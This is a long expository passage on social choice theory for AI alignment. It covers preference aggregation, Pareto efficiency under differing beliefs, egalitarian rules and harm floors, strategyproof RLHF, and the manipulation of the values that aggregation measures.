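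Equalising the lengths takes only a simple rescaling, which is enough to put N ahead of M in the example above. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because developers may have to reweight their comparisons or collect new ones, and a language model's features can have hundreds of dimensions.

Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles instead of many people. A developer who trains a system to be helpful, honest and harmless would be surprised if an answer that was worse on all three counts got the higher reward. With only three principles, unanimity should also be fairly common.

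### What it costs to enforce agreement

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how far a linear model has to bend to respect unanimous and majority preferences. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that puts every such pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it but keep all the unanimous ones. (They also note that one number in the proof by Ge and colleagues is wrong, but that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

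The method was tested on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation. Each trial sampled 500 votes, in each of which five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. With a margin of 0.00001, the total correction was about 0.002. Using corrections without the features would have required a total of at most 0.02, so the method relied mostly on the features.

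The corrections apply only to the listed statements, so a developer can't use them to score new statements. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises errors made by the linear part alone. The table shows how often each linear model reversed the preferences in the data.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% |
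| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Correction plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first column is the fairer comparison because reversing a unanimous preference is an error under every rule considered so far. Reversing a narrow majority may not be an error, since a Bradley-Terry model is meant to recover the Borda ranking, which can itself go against a narrow majority. In the first column, standard training got about one pair in 45 wrong and the best alternative about one in 230.

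These figures come from the votes used to fit the models, so they don't show how well the methods would respect agreement about new statements. The overall error rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, but agreement among the five voters on each pair is much weaker than unanimity across a population.

### The cake that settles a bet

Pareto efficiency has stranger consequences when people disagree about facts as well as values. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

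Splitting the cake evenly gives Alice and Bob a utility of 20 each. Alternatively, the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This policy is effectively a bet on the cake's color, and both expect more from it than from an even split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this. The colour makes no difference to how much either of them enjoys the cake, so the same option comes out best whichever colour the robot sees:

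| Fixed weight on Alice | Robot's decision | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Split evenly | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But in each case one option is an even split and the other gives everything to one person, so the other person still expects no more than 20.

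This may seem to contradict the earlier result that every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum. The difference is in when the robot applies the weights. The earlier result concerns what each person expects from a whole policy, before anyone has seen the cake. If Alice's weight is w, the sum to maximise is:

w × (Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs) + (1 − w) × (Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs)

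Each expected utility is a sum over the two colours. For a red cake, Alice's utility is multiplied by w × 0.9 and Bob's by (1 − w) × 0.1. With equal starting weights, the robot should count Alice's utility nine times as much as Bob's once it sees that the cake is red. Her share of the weight is then 90 per cent, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake, and Bob gets it if the cake is green. Any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. If each of them had been only 60 per cent sure, equal starting weights would have led to an even split.

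Critch and Russell prove the general rule for a system that makes a series of observations and decisions. To be efficient, the system must judge each option for each person by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability those beliefs gave to everything it has observed so far. This resembles how a rational person updates beliefs on new evidence, except that the evidence changes whose interests take priority. If everyone has the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so their ratios stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's case.

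They present this as a reason for rivals to share an AI system. Two nations that disagree about the future might each expect to gain more from a system that settles their bets than from one with fixed weights, and so be less tempted to race to build their own. They acknowledge that the arrangement also depends on the loser keeping to it after the bet is settled.

For a public system, the consequences look worse. Suppose Group 2 objects to the fasting plan on principle and also believes that one in five people who try such a fast will faint, while Group 1 believes that one in a hundred will. The system then learns that ten people fasted and none fainted. This had a probability of 90 per cent under Group 1's beliefs and 11 per cent under Group 2's, so Group 1's weight rises more than eightfold relative to Group 2's. If each person started with equal weight, the system stops declining and gives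 the full plan. Group 2's members lose their influence because they were bad at predicting fainting, even though their objection had nothing to do with it.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob together expect 54 from the bet, but no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total. Whatever the cake's colour, one of them will get 30 and the other nothing, which is 10 less in total than an even split. They both favour the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour.

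In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin objects that the Pareto principle treats people who agree for conflicting reasons the same as people who agree for the same reasons. He calls agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment are both happy to require a two-thirds majority because each side believes it makes up more than two thirds of the voters.

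A defender of the bet can reply that Alice and Bob are adults who both want to bet, so a robot that refuses is putting its own judgment above theirs. Critch and Russell assume that each knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change their own. The reply is good for two parties who have negotiated a contract, but much weaker for the millions of users of a chatbot, who have never heard one another's reasons or agreed to stake their influence on a forecast.

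Economists have tried to keep the Pareto principle while excluding spurious cases. One proposal is to respect unanimity only when people agree about the relevant probabilities, which would rule out the cake bet. But *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a remaining problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato called "complementary ignorance". Suppose three horses race, and Alice learns only that horse 1 lost, while Bob learns only that horse 2 lost. Both give horse 3 a probability of one half, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that one of the other two won. Because their probabilities agree, the restricted principle requires society to be indifferent too. Yet if they pooled what they know, they would see that horse 3 won.

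*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds spurious agreement even between two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities possible. It proposes respecting unanimity only where people have the same tastes. That avoids the problem, but the principle then gives little guidance for a population divided over values.

Keeping the unrestricted principle also has a drawback. As *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts, Hylland, Zeckhauser and Mongin showed that the principle leads to dictatorship if people's beliefs differ and society must maximise expected utility using a single set of beliefs. The paper proves a similar result for more flexible kinds of social preference. Critch and Russell's robot avoids this problem because it uses Alice's probabilities for Alice's utility and Bob's for Bob's,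 rather than a single set of beliefs.

Comparison data can hide the same problem. All 100 people in the four-option example prefer a referral to an evasive answer (D), but Group 1 may expect most doctors to approve the fast, while Group 2 expects most doctors to forbid it. At least one group would then be wrong, but the comparisons would look the same as if everyone agreed about what doctors do. In this case D loses anyway, because everyone also prefers declining over D. Where a unanimous preference decides the outcome, a developer could ask annotators what they expect each answer to lead to, as well as which one they prefer.

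## Choosing among efficient targets: the worst-off, harm floors and products of utilities

Pareto efficiency rules out only the evasive answer (D) in the four-option example. A developer who wants to choose between the full plan (A), declining (B) and the referral (C) can ask how evenly each one treats people. Three kinds of rule do this:

- The max-min rule chooses the option under which the worst-off person or group does best.
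- The product rule, also known as the Nash product, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them.
- A floor rule maximises average utility among the options that give everyone at least some minimum.

When groups differ in size, the product rule raises each group's utility to the power of that group's share of the population, then multiplies the results. Here that gives (Group 1's utility)^0.55 × (Group 2's utility)^0.45.

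| Answer | Average | Worse-off group | Weighted product | Meets a floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer in full | 5.50 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B. Decline | 6.15 | 3 | 5.16 | No |
| C. Information and a referral | 6.00 | 6 | 6.00 | Yes |
| D. Answer evasively | 3.35 | 2 | 3.02 | No |

All three rules pick C, which costs 0.15 in average utility compared with B.

If the system can mix answers at random, the floor and product rules move slightly towards B. With a floor of 5, the system can decline one time in three, which gives Group 1 exactly 5 on average and raises the overall average to 6.05. Under the product rule, it declines 7.5 per cent of the time. Max-min stays at C, because any mixture makes one of the groups worse off. A floor on averages is weaker protection than it may sound, because a member of Group 1 whose request the system declines still gets a 3.

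The mean, product and max-min rules belong to one family, which Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, credit to the economist Hervé Moulin. In its standard form, the family ranks options by the sum, over groups, of

population share × utility^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the mean rule. As α approaches 1 it ranks options as the product rule does, and as α grows without limit it approaches max-min. In the four-option example, C overtakes B once α reaches about 0.15, so even a slight aversion to inequality changes the target.

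### Units, levels and the zero point

These rules need different information about how people's utilities compare. Suppose we have measured Group 2's utilities wrongly, and have to add 20 points to all of them or multiply them by 0.4:

| Correction to Group 2's utilities | Mean | Max-min | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | C | C |
| Add 20 | B | A | A |
| Multiply by 0.4 | A | B | C |

The mean rule depends on the unit but, unlike max-min, not on who is better off to begin with. After the addition, Group 2 always does better than Group 1, so max-min depends only on how Group 1 does and selects the full plan.

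The product rule needs no common unit, because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant changes every option's product by the same factor. This is an advantage over averaging, where the choice of unit causes a lot of trouble. But the rule needs a zero point for each person, because it responds to proportional losses. A 6-point loss reduces the product to zero if it takes someone from 6 to 0, but lowers it by only about 23% if it takes them from 26 to 20.

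In a negotiation, the natural zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. For a chatbot, the zero is less clear. It could be having no system at all, or getting the evasive answer. If D is the zero, the full plan is excluded because it leaves Group 2 below zero. With this zero, C beats B only narrowly, by 2.14 to 2.06. Moore and colleagues avoid the problem by using only utilities of 1 or more.

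Some fairness rules need only people's rankings. *Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, adapts several of these rules to AI systems, including one called quantile fairness. The method translates rankings into volumes within the space of possible policies, so it can measure what share of policies a person would like less than a given one. A crude version for four answers compares the worst position each answer has in anyone's ranking. C is second for both groups, while B is third for Group 1 and A is last for Group 2, so this rule picks C without using utilities.

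### When a tiny group decides

Max-min ignores how many people are badly off and how much others lose by helping them. Suppose one person in a million gives the evasive answer, D, a 3 and every other answer at most a 1, and everyone else belongs to Group 1 or Group 2. The lowest utility is 2 under D and at most 1 under any other answer. Max-min therefore picks D, although everyone else prefers the referral, and average utility falls from 6.00 to 3.35.

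A defender might say that the rule is meant for such cases, because a small benefit to everyone else may not justify the referral if it would seriously injure that one person. This is persuasive when the low number represents an injury, but less so when it represents a strong opinion or a mistake on a questionnaire. Applying max-min to groups rather than individuals would reduce any one person's influence, but the result would depend on how the developer draws the groups.

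The product rule gives almost no weight to the lone dissenter, whose utility has an exponent of one millionth. But if that utility is exactly zero, the whole product is zero, which gives the dissenter a veto.

Max-min can also choose an inefficient answer when there is a tie. If a fifth answer gave Group 1 a 6 and Group 2 a 7, it would rank no higher than C under max-min. Wojtowicz and colleagues solve this by setting the floor at the best achievable minimum and then maximising the average, which works if everyone has a positive weight.

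### Setting the floor

Whoever sets the floor can decide the result. If the system must give everyone the same answer, B still wins with a floor of 3 or less, C wins with a floor above 3 and up to 6, and no answer meets a floor above 6.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several ways to make the level less arbitrary. One is to require that nobody do worse than if the system chose at random. In the four-option example, a random choice gives each group 5.25 on average, so this floor also selects C. The floor can always be met, since choosing at random meets it.

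A floor could instead guarantee everyone what they would get if the system followed a randomly drawn person, which is 6.85 for Group 1 and 4.5 for Group 2. C fails this test because it gives Group 1 only 6. The best policy that passes gives the full plan about 21 per cent of the time and the referral otherwise, with an average of 5.89. Two floors that both sound reasonable can therefore lead to different policies, since under the other floor the system never gives out the full plan.

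A floor gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. With random mixing and a floor of 5, the result is the same as raising Group 1's weight from 0.55 to 0.60 while leaving Group 2's at 0.45. At those weights B and C tie, and the floor determines how often the system gives each. The extra 0.05 is also the amount by which average utility falls when the floor is raised by one point.

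Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer constraint, in which people accept a personal loss if the public gains enough. Each person has a degree of public spirit γ between 0 and 1, and accepts a change if

(1 − γ) × own loss ≤ γ × gain in average utility

Moving from C to B takes three points from each member of Group 1 and raises the average by 0.15. They would accept the move only if γ were at least 0.95, which is close to caring only about the average.

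Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that harm floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but reply that ordinary RLHF already distributes harm among people through the choice of who labels the data. A published floor at least gives people something specific to object to.

### Harm in four sets of human choices

We can see how these rules treat actual people in the four datasets of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies. The researchers measure utility relative to a coin toss, so anyone with a negative total would have been better off if the system had ignored everybody and tossed a coin.

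The most detailed results are for the 2,387 people who judged language model replies. The mean rule, standard RLHF and following a randomly drawn person each left some of them worse off than the coin toss did. Following a randomly drawn person can harm people even though everyone has the same chance of being drawn. If people split 80 to 20 on a question, the minority gets its way only a fifth of the time, compared with half the time under a coin toss. Someone who is usually in the minority on questions they care about therefore loses overall.

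The table shows how much of the best achievable average utility each population lost when the system followed random people. It also shows the average gap between the majority and minority shares, and how often the fitted vectors correctly predicted choices the researchers had held back.

| Dataset | Utility lost | Gap between the sides | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 88% |
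| Language model replies | 26.0% | 60 points | 75% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 80% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60% |

The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided. Shared aims don't fully explain the pattern. Participants in the food study mostly wanted the same things, yet they lost more than the language model annotators, whose aims often differed. The food study had only 19 participants.

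Following random people did have one egalitarian advantage, in that it produced the smallest differences in utility between participants in all four datasets when people's choices were highly consistent.

Floors kept everyone in the language model data at or above the chosen level, but average utility dropped as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. If the researchers removed one of them, the system could move back towards the mean rule, and everyone else gained. A similar pattern appeared when each person could lose at most 5 per cent of their own best possible result. Floors therefore share max-min's problem in a milder form, since a handful of people can determine what everyone else gets.

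Those people are also hard to identify. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much each person's inclusion helped or harmed every other person, once from each random half of each participant's choices. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 in the kidney data, where people had made hundreds of choices, but at only 0.39 for the language model replies and 0.08 for the trolley problems. A floor protects the vector fitted to a person's choices, and a vector that predicts 60 per cent of those choices represents the person poorly. The guarantee would be much more meaningful in the kidney data, where the vectors predict well.

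### Distance from people's positions

The rules above need a utility for every option. Another family starts from people's positions on a scale, such as how cautious an AI system should be from 0 to 10, and looks for the point c that minimises

w₁|x₁ − c|^p + w₂|x₂ − c|^p + … + wₙ|xₙ − c|^p

Here xᵢ is person i's position, wᵢ is that person's weight, and p controls how much large distances matter. Suppose five people with equal weights have positions 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10:

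| Power p | Chosen point | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the median) | 14 | 92 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 (the mean) | 16 | 72 | 7 |
| Infinity | 5 (the midpoint) | 20 | 92 | 5 |

At p = 1, the result is the median, which majority voting also selects when people prefer points closer to their own. As p rises, the result moves closer to the person at 10. At infinity, only the two extreme positions affect the result, as in max-min. If the person at 10 moved to 20, the median would stay at 1, the mean would rise to 5, and the midpoint between the extremes would rise to 10.

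Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, applied this family to 34 countries in the European Values Study to produce a single European ranking of religiosity and permissiveness. They treated the share of a country's respondents who said religion was important in their lives as the strength of that country's preference for religiosity. The figures ran from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia, with 0.5 meaning indifference.

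With p = 1 and equal weight for every country, the consensus was 0.504, which Lera-Leri and colleagues interpret as a barely noticeable preference for religiosity. The method could also have given a slight preference for permissiveness, because with an even number of countries, any point between the middle two, Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, gives the same total distance. Weighting countries by population lowered the consensus to 0.444, which favours permissiveness, because Germany, France and Britain lean that way.

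At p = infinity, the consensus was 0.58 with either set of weights. This is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, so two countries determined the result for 34 countries with about 687 million people. The weights have no effect here because the result depends only on the largest distance.

The choice of p could also reverse a practical judgment. Lera-Leri and colleagues estimated how religious and non-religious people in each country viewed adoption by same-sex couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. With population weights, the consensus judgment of non-religious people went from 0.187 (mild approval) at p = 1 to −0.077 (mild disapproval) at p = ∞.

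They present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about European values. The caution is needed because people in a country where 94 per cent call religion important do not necessarily care about it more intensely than people in a country where 60 per cent do. Treating each country as one person also means that protecting the "worst-off" protects the most unusual country rather than the most unusual people within it.

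The same value of p can produce a more egalitarian target in one case than in another, so a developer can't call a target egalitarian based on p alone. In the population-weighted data, p = 2.5 gave a result closer to the egalitarian extreme for judgments about actions, but slightly closer to the p = 1 result for the ranking of values.

Combining values is also difficult when people use the same word for different things. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give the example of two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A consensus would still rank security first, but with an averaged meaning that neither accepts. Abia and colleagues suggest combining people's interpretations only when the differences are small.

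### Which compromises people endorse

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer compromises that maximise the sum of benefits or their product. They asked American adults, recruited online, to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal saved two groups $101 on each medical visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

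When the two rules gave different proposals, participants mostly chose the one from the product rule. The researchers showed some participants charts of the benefits, in case the numbers were hard to compare.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
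| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The charts didn't push people towards the rules they represented. The areas corresponded to the sum and the volumes to the product, but support for the product was strongest with the area chart. The charts do seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, 42 per cent of participants chose it without charts, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with them.

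Participants also preferred the product's result to max-min's when the two differed. This fits earlier experiments, which Moore and colleagues cite, in which people chose to maximise the total rather than help only the worst-off. The product also did better than a sum with an inequality penalty of any size when those two rules gave different results.

These results are good evidence that people dislike very unequal compromises, but weaker evidence that they reject averaging utilities. The proposals listed dollars, minutes, days and years of life, not utilities. Someone who thinks the first $50 matters more than the next $50 could add up everyone's utility and still choose the equal split. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product of the benefits is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a person who multiplies utilities from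 a utilitarian who believes that benefits have diminishing value.

The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for an even split. All the groups in the main scenarios were the same size, so the results don't show whether people would still favour the product if the group that lost out were one person in a million.

Moore and colleagues also checked how often the sum and product disagree in existing datasets. They disagreed in 15 per cent of cases in a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only about 1 per cent of cases in two others, including data from the Moral Machine. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on how the researchers turned each dataset into utilities. They suggest that the choice between the two rules often makes no difference, though it would still matter in many cases for a widely used system.

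### The data that egalitarian rules need

A developer can't apply any of these rules to ordinary comparison data, in which each annotator judges one pair of responses. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but max-min and the product rule favor the first. People split evenly between the two responses, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so a developer with one comparison per person can't tell a divided population from an indifferent one.

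Two comparisons from the same person can help, because they show which preferences go together. In the first of the two populations that pooled comparisons can't distinguish, half the people rank the answers X, Y, Z and half rank them Z, Y, X. In the second, half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. If the developer asks each person to compare X with Y and then Y with Z, everyone who prefers X to Y will also prefer Y to Z in the first population, but Z to Y in the second.

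The general results on two comparisons per person assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that some other mild conditions hold. A developer who knows the proportion of each type of person in the population can apply any rule, although max-min still requires a way to compare how well off different people are.

Collecting more comparisons won't reveal every egalitarian preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that some priorities concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Someone may want a system to avoid harming one group disproportionately, but whether a decision harms that group disproportionately depends on the system's other decisions. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't detect the most extreme priorities of this kind at all, even if the developer knows that people might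 have them.

Applying an egalitarian rule to one request at a time can also leave both groups worse off. Suppose the system gets a second kind of request as often as the one about fasting, with the two groups' utilities swapped. Applying max-min to each request separately selects the compromise both times and gives each group 6. If the system instead gives Group 2 its favourite answer about fasting and Group 1 its favourite answer to the other request, each group gets 3 half the time and 10 half the time, for an average of 6.5. An annotator who sees only the fasting request cannot propose this exchange.

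Flanigan and Si recommend asking people directly about their priorities for the whole system, in their own words and through structured questions, and using those priorities to interpret their answers about particular cases. A member of Group 1 could then say they would accept a refusal on fasting if the system followed their views in other cases.

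## Strategic reports and manipulation of the values being measured

Most of the results so far assume that people report their preferences honestly, but they may have reason not to. If everyone in the four-option example is honest, the mean rule selects declining (B), which Group 1 values at only 3. Suppose Group 1's members instead give the full plan (A) a 10 and everything else a 0. The reported averages become 5.5 for A, 4.5 for B, 2.7 for the referral (C) and 2.25 for the evasive answer (D), so A wins. Each member of Group 1 gains seven points and each member of Group 2 loses ten.

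Group 2 can't offset this, because it already gives B the highest possible rating and A the lowest. If both groups exaggerate as much as the scale allows, the mean rule counts only first choices and ignores how strongly people feel. Each person in Group 1 who exaggerates lowers B's total by three points, and B leads A by 65, so at least 22 of the 55 must exaggerate for the full plan (A) to win. Three people are enough to get the referral (C), which they also prefer to B. If they rate C at 10 and B at 0, C's total rises from 600 to 612 and B's falls from 615 to 606.

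Either group can change the winner under the Borda count, which standard RLHF approximates, by misreporting its rankings. With honest rankings, C beats B by 200 points to 190. Six members of Group 2 can make B win by ranking C last. Group 1 can make A win if all its members rank D second, C third and B last. If Group 1 does this and Group 2 also moves D to second, ahead of C, D wins with 200 points. Both groups wanted something better than the referral (C), but they end up with an evasive answer (D) that they like less.

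Annotators who compare pairs can do the same thing by choosing the evasive answer over the referral. An and Du suggest that rules that respect head-to-head majorities are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. That is true in this example, where neither group can gain by misreporting under majority rule, but not in the earlier example with three groups, whose majorities form a cycle. If the developer breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A wins, and the 25 people who rank C first get their last choice. If they claim to like B best, B beats both A and C by 60 to 40, and they get their second choice.

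There is some evidence that people misreport in practice. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast, and cites findings that many Mechanical Turk workers lie about their demographics or experience to get better-paid tasks. Lies about demographics matter for alignment targets because a developer who reweights annotators by age or religion relies on what they say about themselves. But neither example shows annotators misreporting their values to steer a model. A contractor paid to label data may not know the aggregation rule or care much about the result, whereas a campaign group that joins a public consultation could know the rule and care about the result.

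### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever other people report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that very few rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings without using chance. If people can hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite of those options.

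Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any kind of report, so asking for ratings instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem. Relaxing the theorem's other conditions does avoid it. Majority rule is strategyproof when only two options can win, and other rules become strategyproof if they use chance or if people's preferences have a suitable structure. The theorem shows only that somebody could gain in some situation, not how often such situations arise or whether the person would know enough to take advantage.

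Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what the theorem implies for training. In their model, each labeller judges a fixed set of comparisons and wants the trained system to serve their own preferences. The researchers showed that two existing methods for learning from diverse labellers are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single labeller who pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the achievable average utility.

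Strategyproof methods also have a poor guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, these methods achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average in the worst case, or 1 per cent with a hundred labellers. Such a method must either follow one fixed labeller, who may disagree with all the rest, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be worthless. Results for real populations can be much better. In the four-option example, following a labeller from Group 1 would produce an average of 5.5, or 89 per cent of the best possible.

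### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and follows that person's reported preferences, so there is no fixed dictator. No one can gain by misreporting, because the person drawn gets their favourite by reporting it and the other reports have no effect.

In the four-option example, following a random person gives an average of 5.79 (6.85 for Group 1 and 4.5 for Group 2), which is lower than always declining (6.15) or always giving the referral (6.00). The loss can be far larger. Suppose each of a hundred people has a different favourite answer, worth 10 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 9.9 to everybody. Following a random person then gives an average of 0.1.

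Both groups in the four-option example would prefer some mixture of the full plan and the referral over this lottery. But to find such a mixture, the developer would have to ask how much each group likes the referral, and people could answer dishonestly. Feffer and colleagues quote a 1973 theorem by the economist Richard Zeckhauser that no voting system relying on self-interested ballots can guarantee an outcome that is both nondictatorial and Pareto efficient.

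Zeckhauser also doubted that one person should make "momentous social decisions". Drawing a new person for each request would make the overall results depend less on a single draw, but users could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted, as they could with a maximal lottery.

### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a wider family of rules is strategyproof if every query offers two options and each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Each person's preferences determine which option they vote for on each query, and the votes determine how likely the system is to choose each option. An extra vote for an option must never make the system less likely to choose it, and an option with all the votes must always win.

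Majority voting on each query meets these conditions. So does random dictatorship, which chooses each side with a probability equal to its share of the votes. People have no reason to lie because their reports affect each query only through the side they take, and supporting the side they dislike can only hurt them. Exaggeration achieves nothing because neither rule depends on how strongly people feel.

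The paper also proves that these rules are unanimous, but under a weaker definition than Arrow's. This weaker definition requires the best result for everyone only when all their preferences are identical. Suppose three equal groups face three yes-or-no queries. A "yes" on each query gives a different group 10 points and costs the other two groups 1 point each. A majority votes "no" every time, although three "yes" answers would leave every group 8 points better off.

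Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to compile a random dictatorship into one model whose varied answers give each person the same average utility as the lottery, so developers don't have to hold a lottery or keep a separate model for each person. The match is over the whole mix of queries and may not hold for each one. It is exact in some cases and only approximate in others. For instance, if everyone agrees about every query, the model has to give the agreed answer with 100 per cent probability, which the logistic function approaches but never reaches.

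However, as we saw, random dictatorship's worst-case loss of average utility has no limit. Suppose one answer would give ten people in a hundred 20 points each and take 1 point from each of the other ninety, raising the average by 1.1 points. A randomly drawn person would choose that answer only a tenth of the time, so a coin toss, which would choose it half the time, would be better. The losses in the four datasets described earlier were much smaller.

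Under the same assumptions, RLHF on pooled comparisons is strategyproof only in the limit where annotators choose perfectly consistently. When their choices are noisy, annotators can always gain by exaggerating. An annotator who would honestly pick x over y 73 per cent of the time can pull the system further towards x by picking it every time. Quality checks that reward consistency may encourage this. Consistent annotators can still manipulate a chatbot trained to give the highest-scoring of many possible answers, as the Borda examples show.

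### Medians

The median resists exaggeration because it depends on which side of the middle people are on, not on how far away they are. Take the five people from the previous section, who want caution levels of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10. Under the mean rule the result is 3, and the person at 4 can raise it to 4 by claiming to want 9. The median is 1, and it stays at 1 if that person reports any number above 1. Reporting a number below 1 would lower the median, moving it further away from 4.

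This works when people's preferences fit on a line, as in Black's condition for avoiding cycles. Hao and Duan trace the result to Hervé Moulin and note that no group can coordinate its reports in a way that benefits all its members, either. They object that a median doesn't give extra weight to the most accurate worker, and propose weighting people by the accuracy of their past reports. That makes sense for traffic reports, which a developer can later check against road sensors, but the developer has no similar way to check who was right about the fasting plan.

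Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the median answer to set numerical thresholds, such as how much bias the public will tolerate in a system that filters job applications. A few extreme answers would then have little effect on the threshold.

Manipulation is harder to prevent when preferences cover many features. The developer can take the median of each feature's weight separately, but Feffer and colleagues note that groups can still manipulate the result by coordinating. With two groups, the majority also gets its way whenever the groups disagree, as it does under averaging once strategic reports reach an equilibrium.

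Kleine Buening and colleagues built a learner on this kind of median:

1. The developer fits a separate set of feature weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, the developer marks out the range of weights that the labeller's data can't rule out.
3. The developer takes the median of each feature's weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
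4. The system adopts the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The learner is only approximately strategyproof because its estimates are uncertain. The bound on what a labeller can gain by lying is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons they make, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The bound also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the system might do.

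The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. With perfect estimates, the learner then amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, so exaggeration doesn't help. But features are often linked. For example, a fasting plan can't become much more detailed without also becoming easier to follow unsafely.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under further restrictions on the population, the policy approaches the highest average utility as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The restrictions are necessary. For example, in a population of two groups, each median is the majority's own weight however many people take part, so a minority with strong feelings never affects the result.

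### Changing who counts and what they value

A strategyproof rule protects only against false reports. Someone could still change whose reports the developer collects, how it collects them, or what people want. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) counts any action as manipulation if it alters society's combined values in a way that gets the actor a result they prefer. He sorts these actions by whether they affect standing (whose values count), measurement or aggregation, and by whether they happen during a system's design or its use.

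Designers can manipulate the result by giving standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. They may not need such crude methods. Baum points out that several designs are ethically defensible, so a designer can work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. In the four-option example, a designer who wants the full plan can appeal to majority rule, one who wants the system to decline can appeal to average utility, and one who wants a referral can appeal to the worst-off. Committing to a rule before seeing the data would make this harder.

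Once the design is fixed, outsiders can still influence the AI by changing whose values are counted. In Baum's most extreme example, there are two countries, and one builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The other kills the first country's people, so the AI follows the attackers' values. Past violence has a similar, unintended effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, and because of genocide, a survey of people alive today gives those values less weight. Milder methods include telling political opponents the wrong day to vote.

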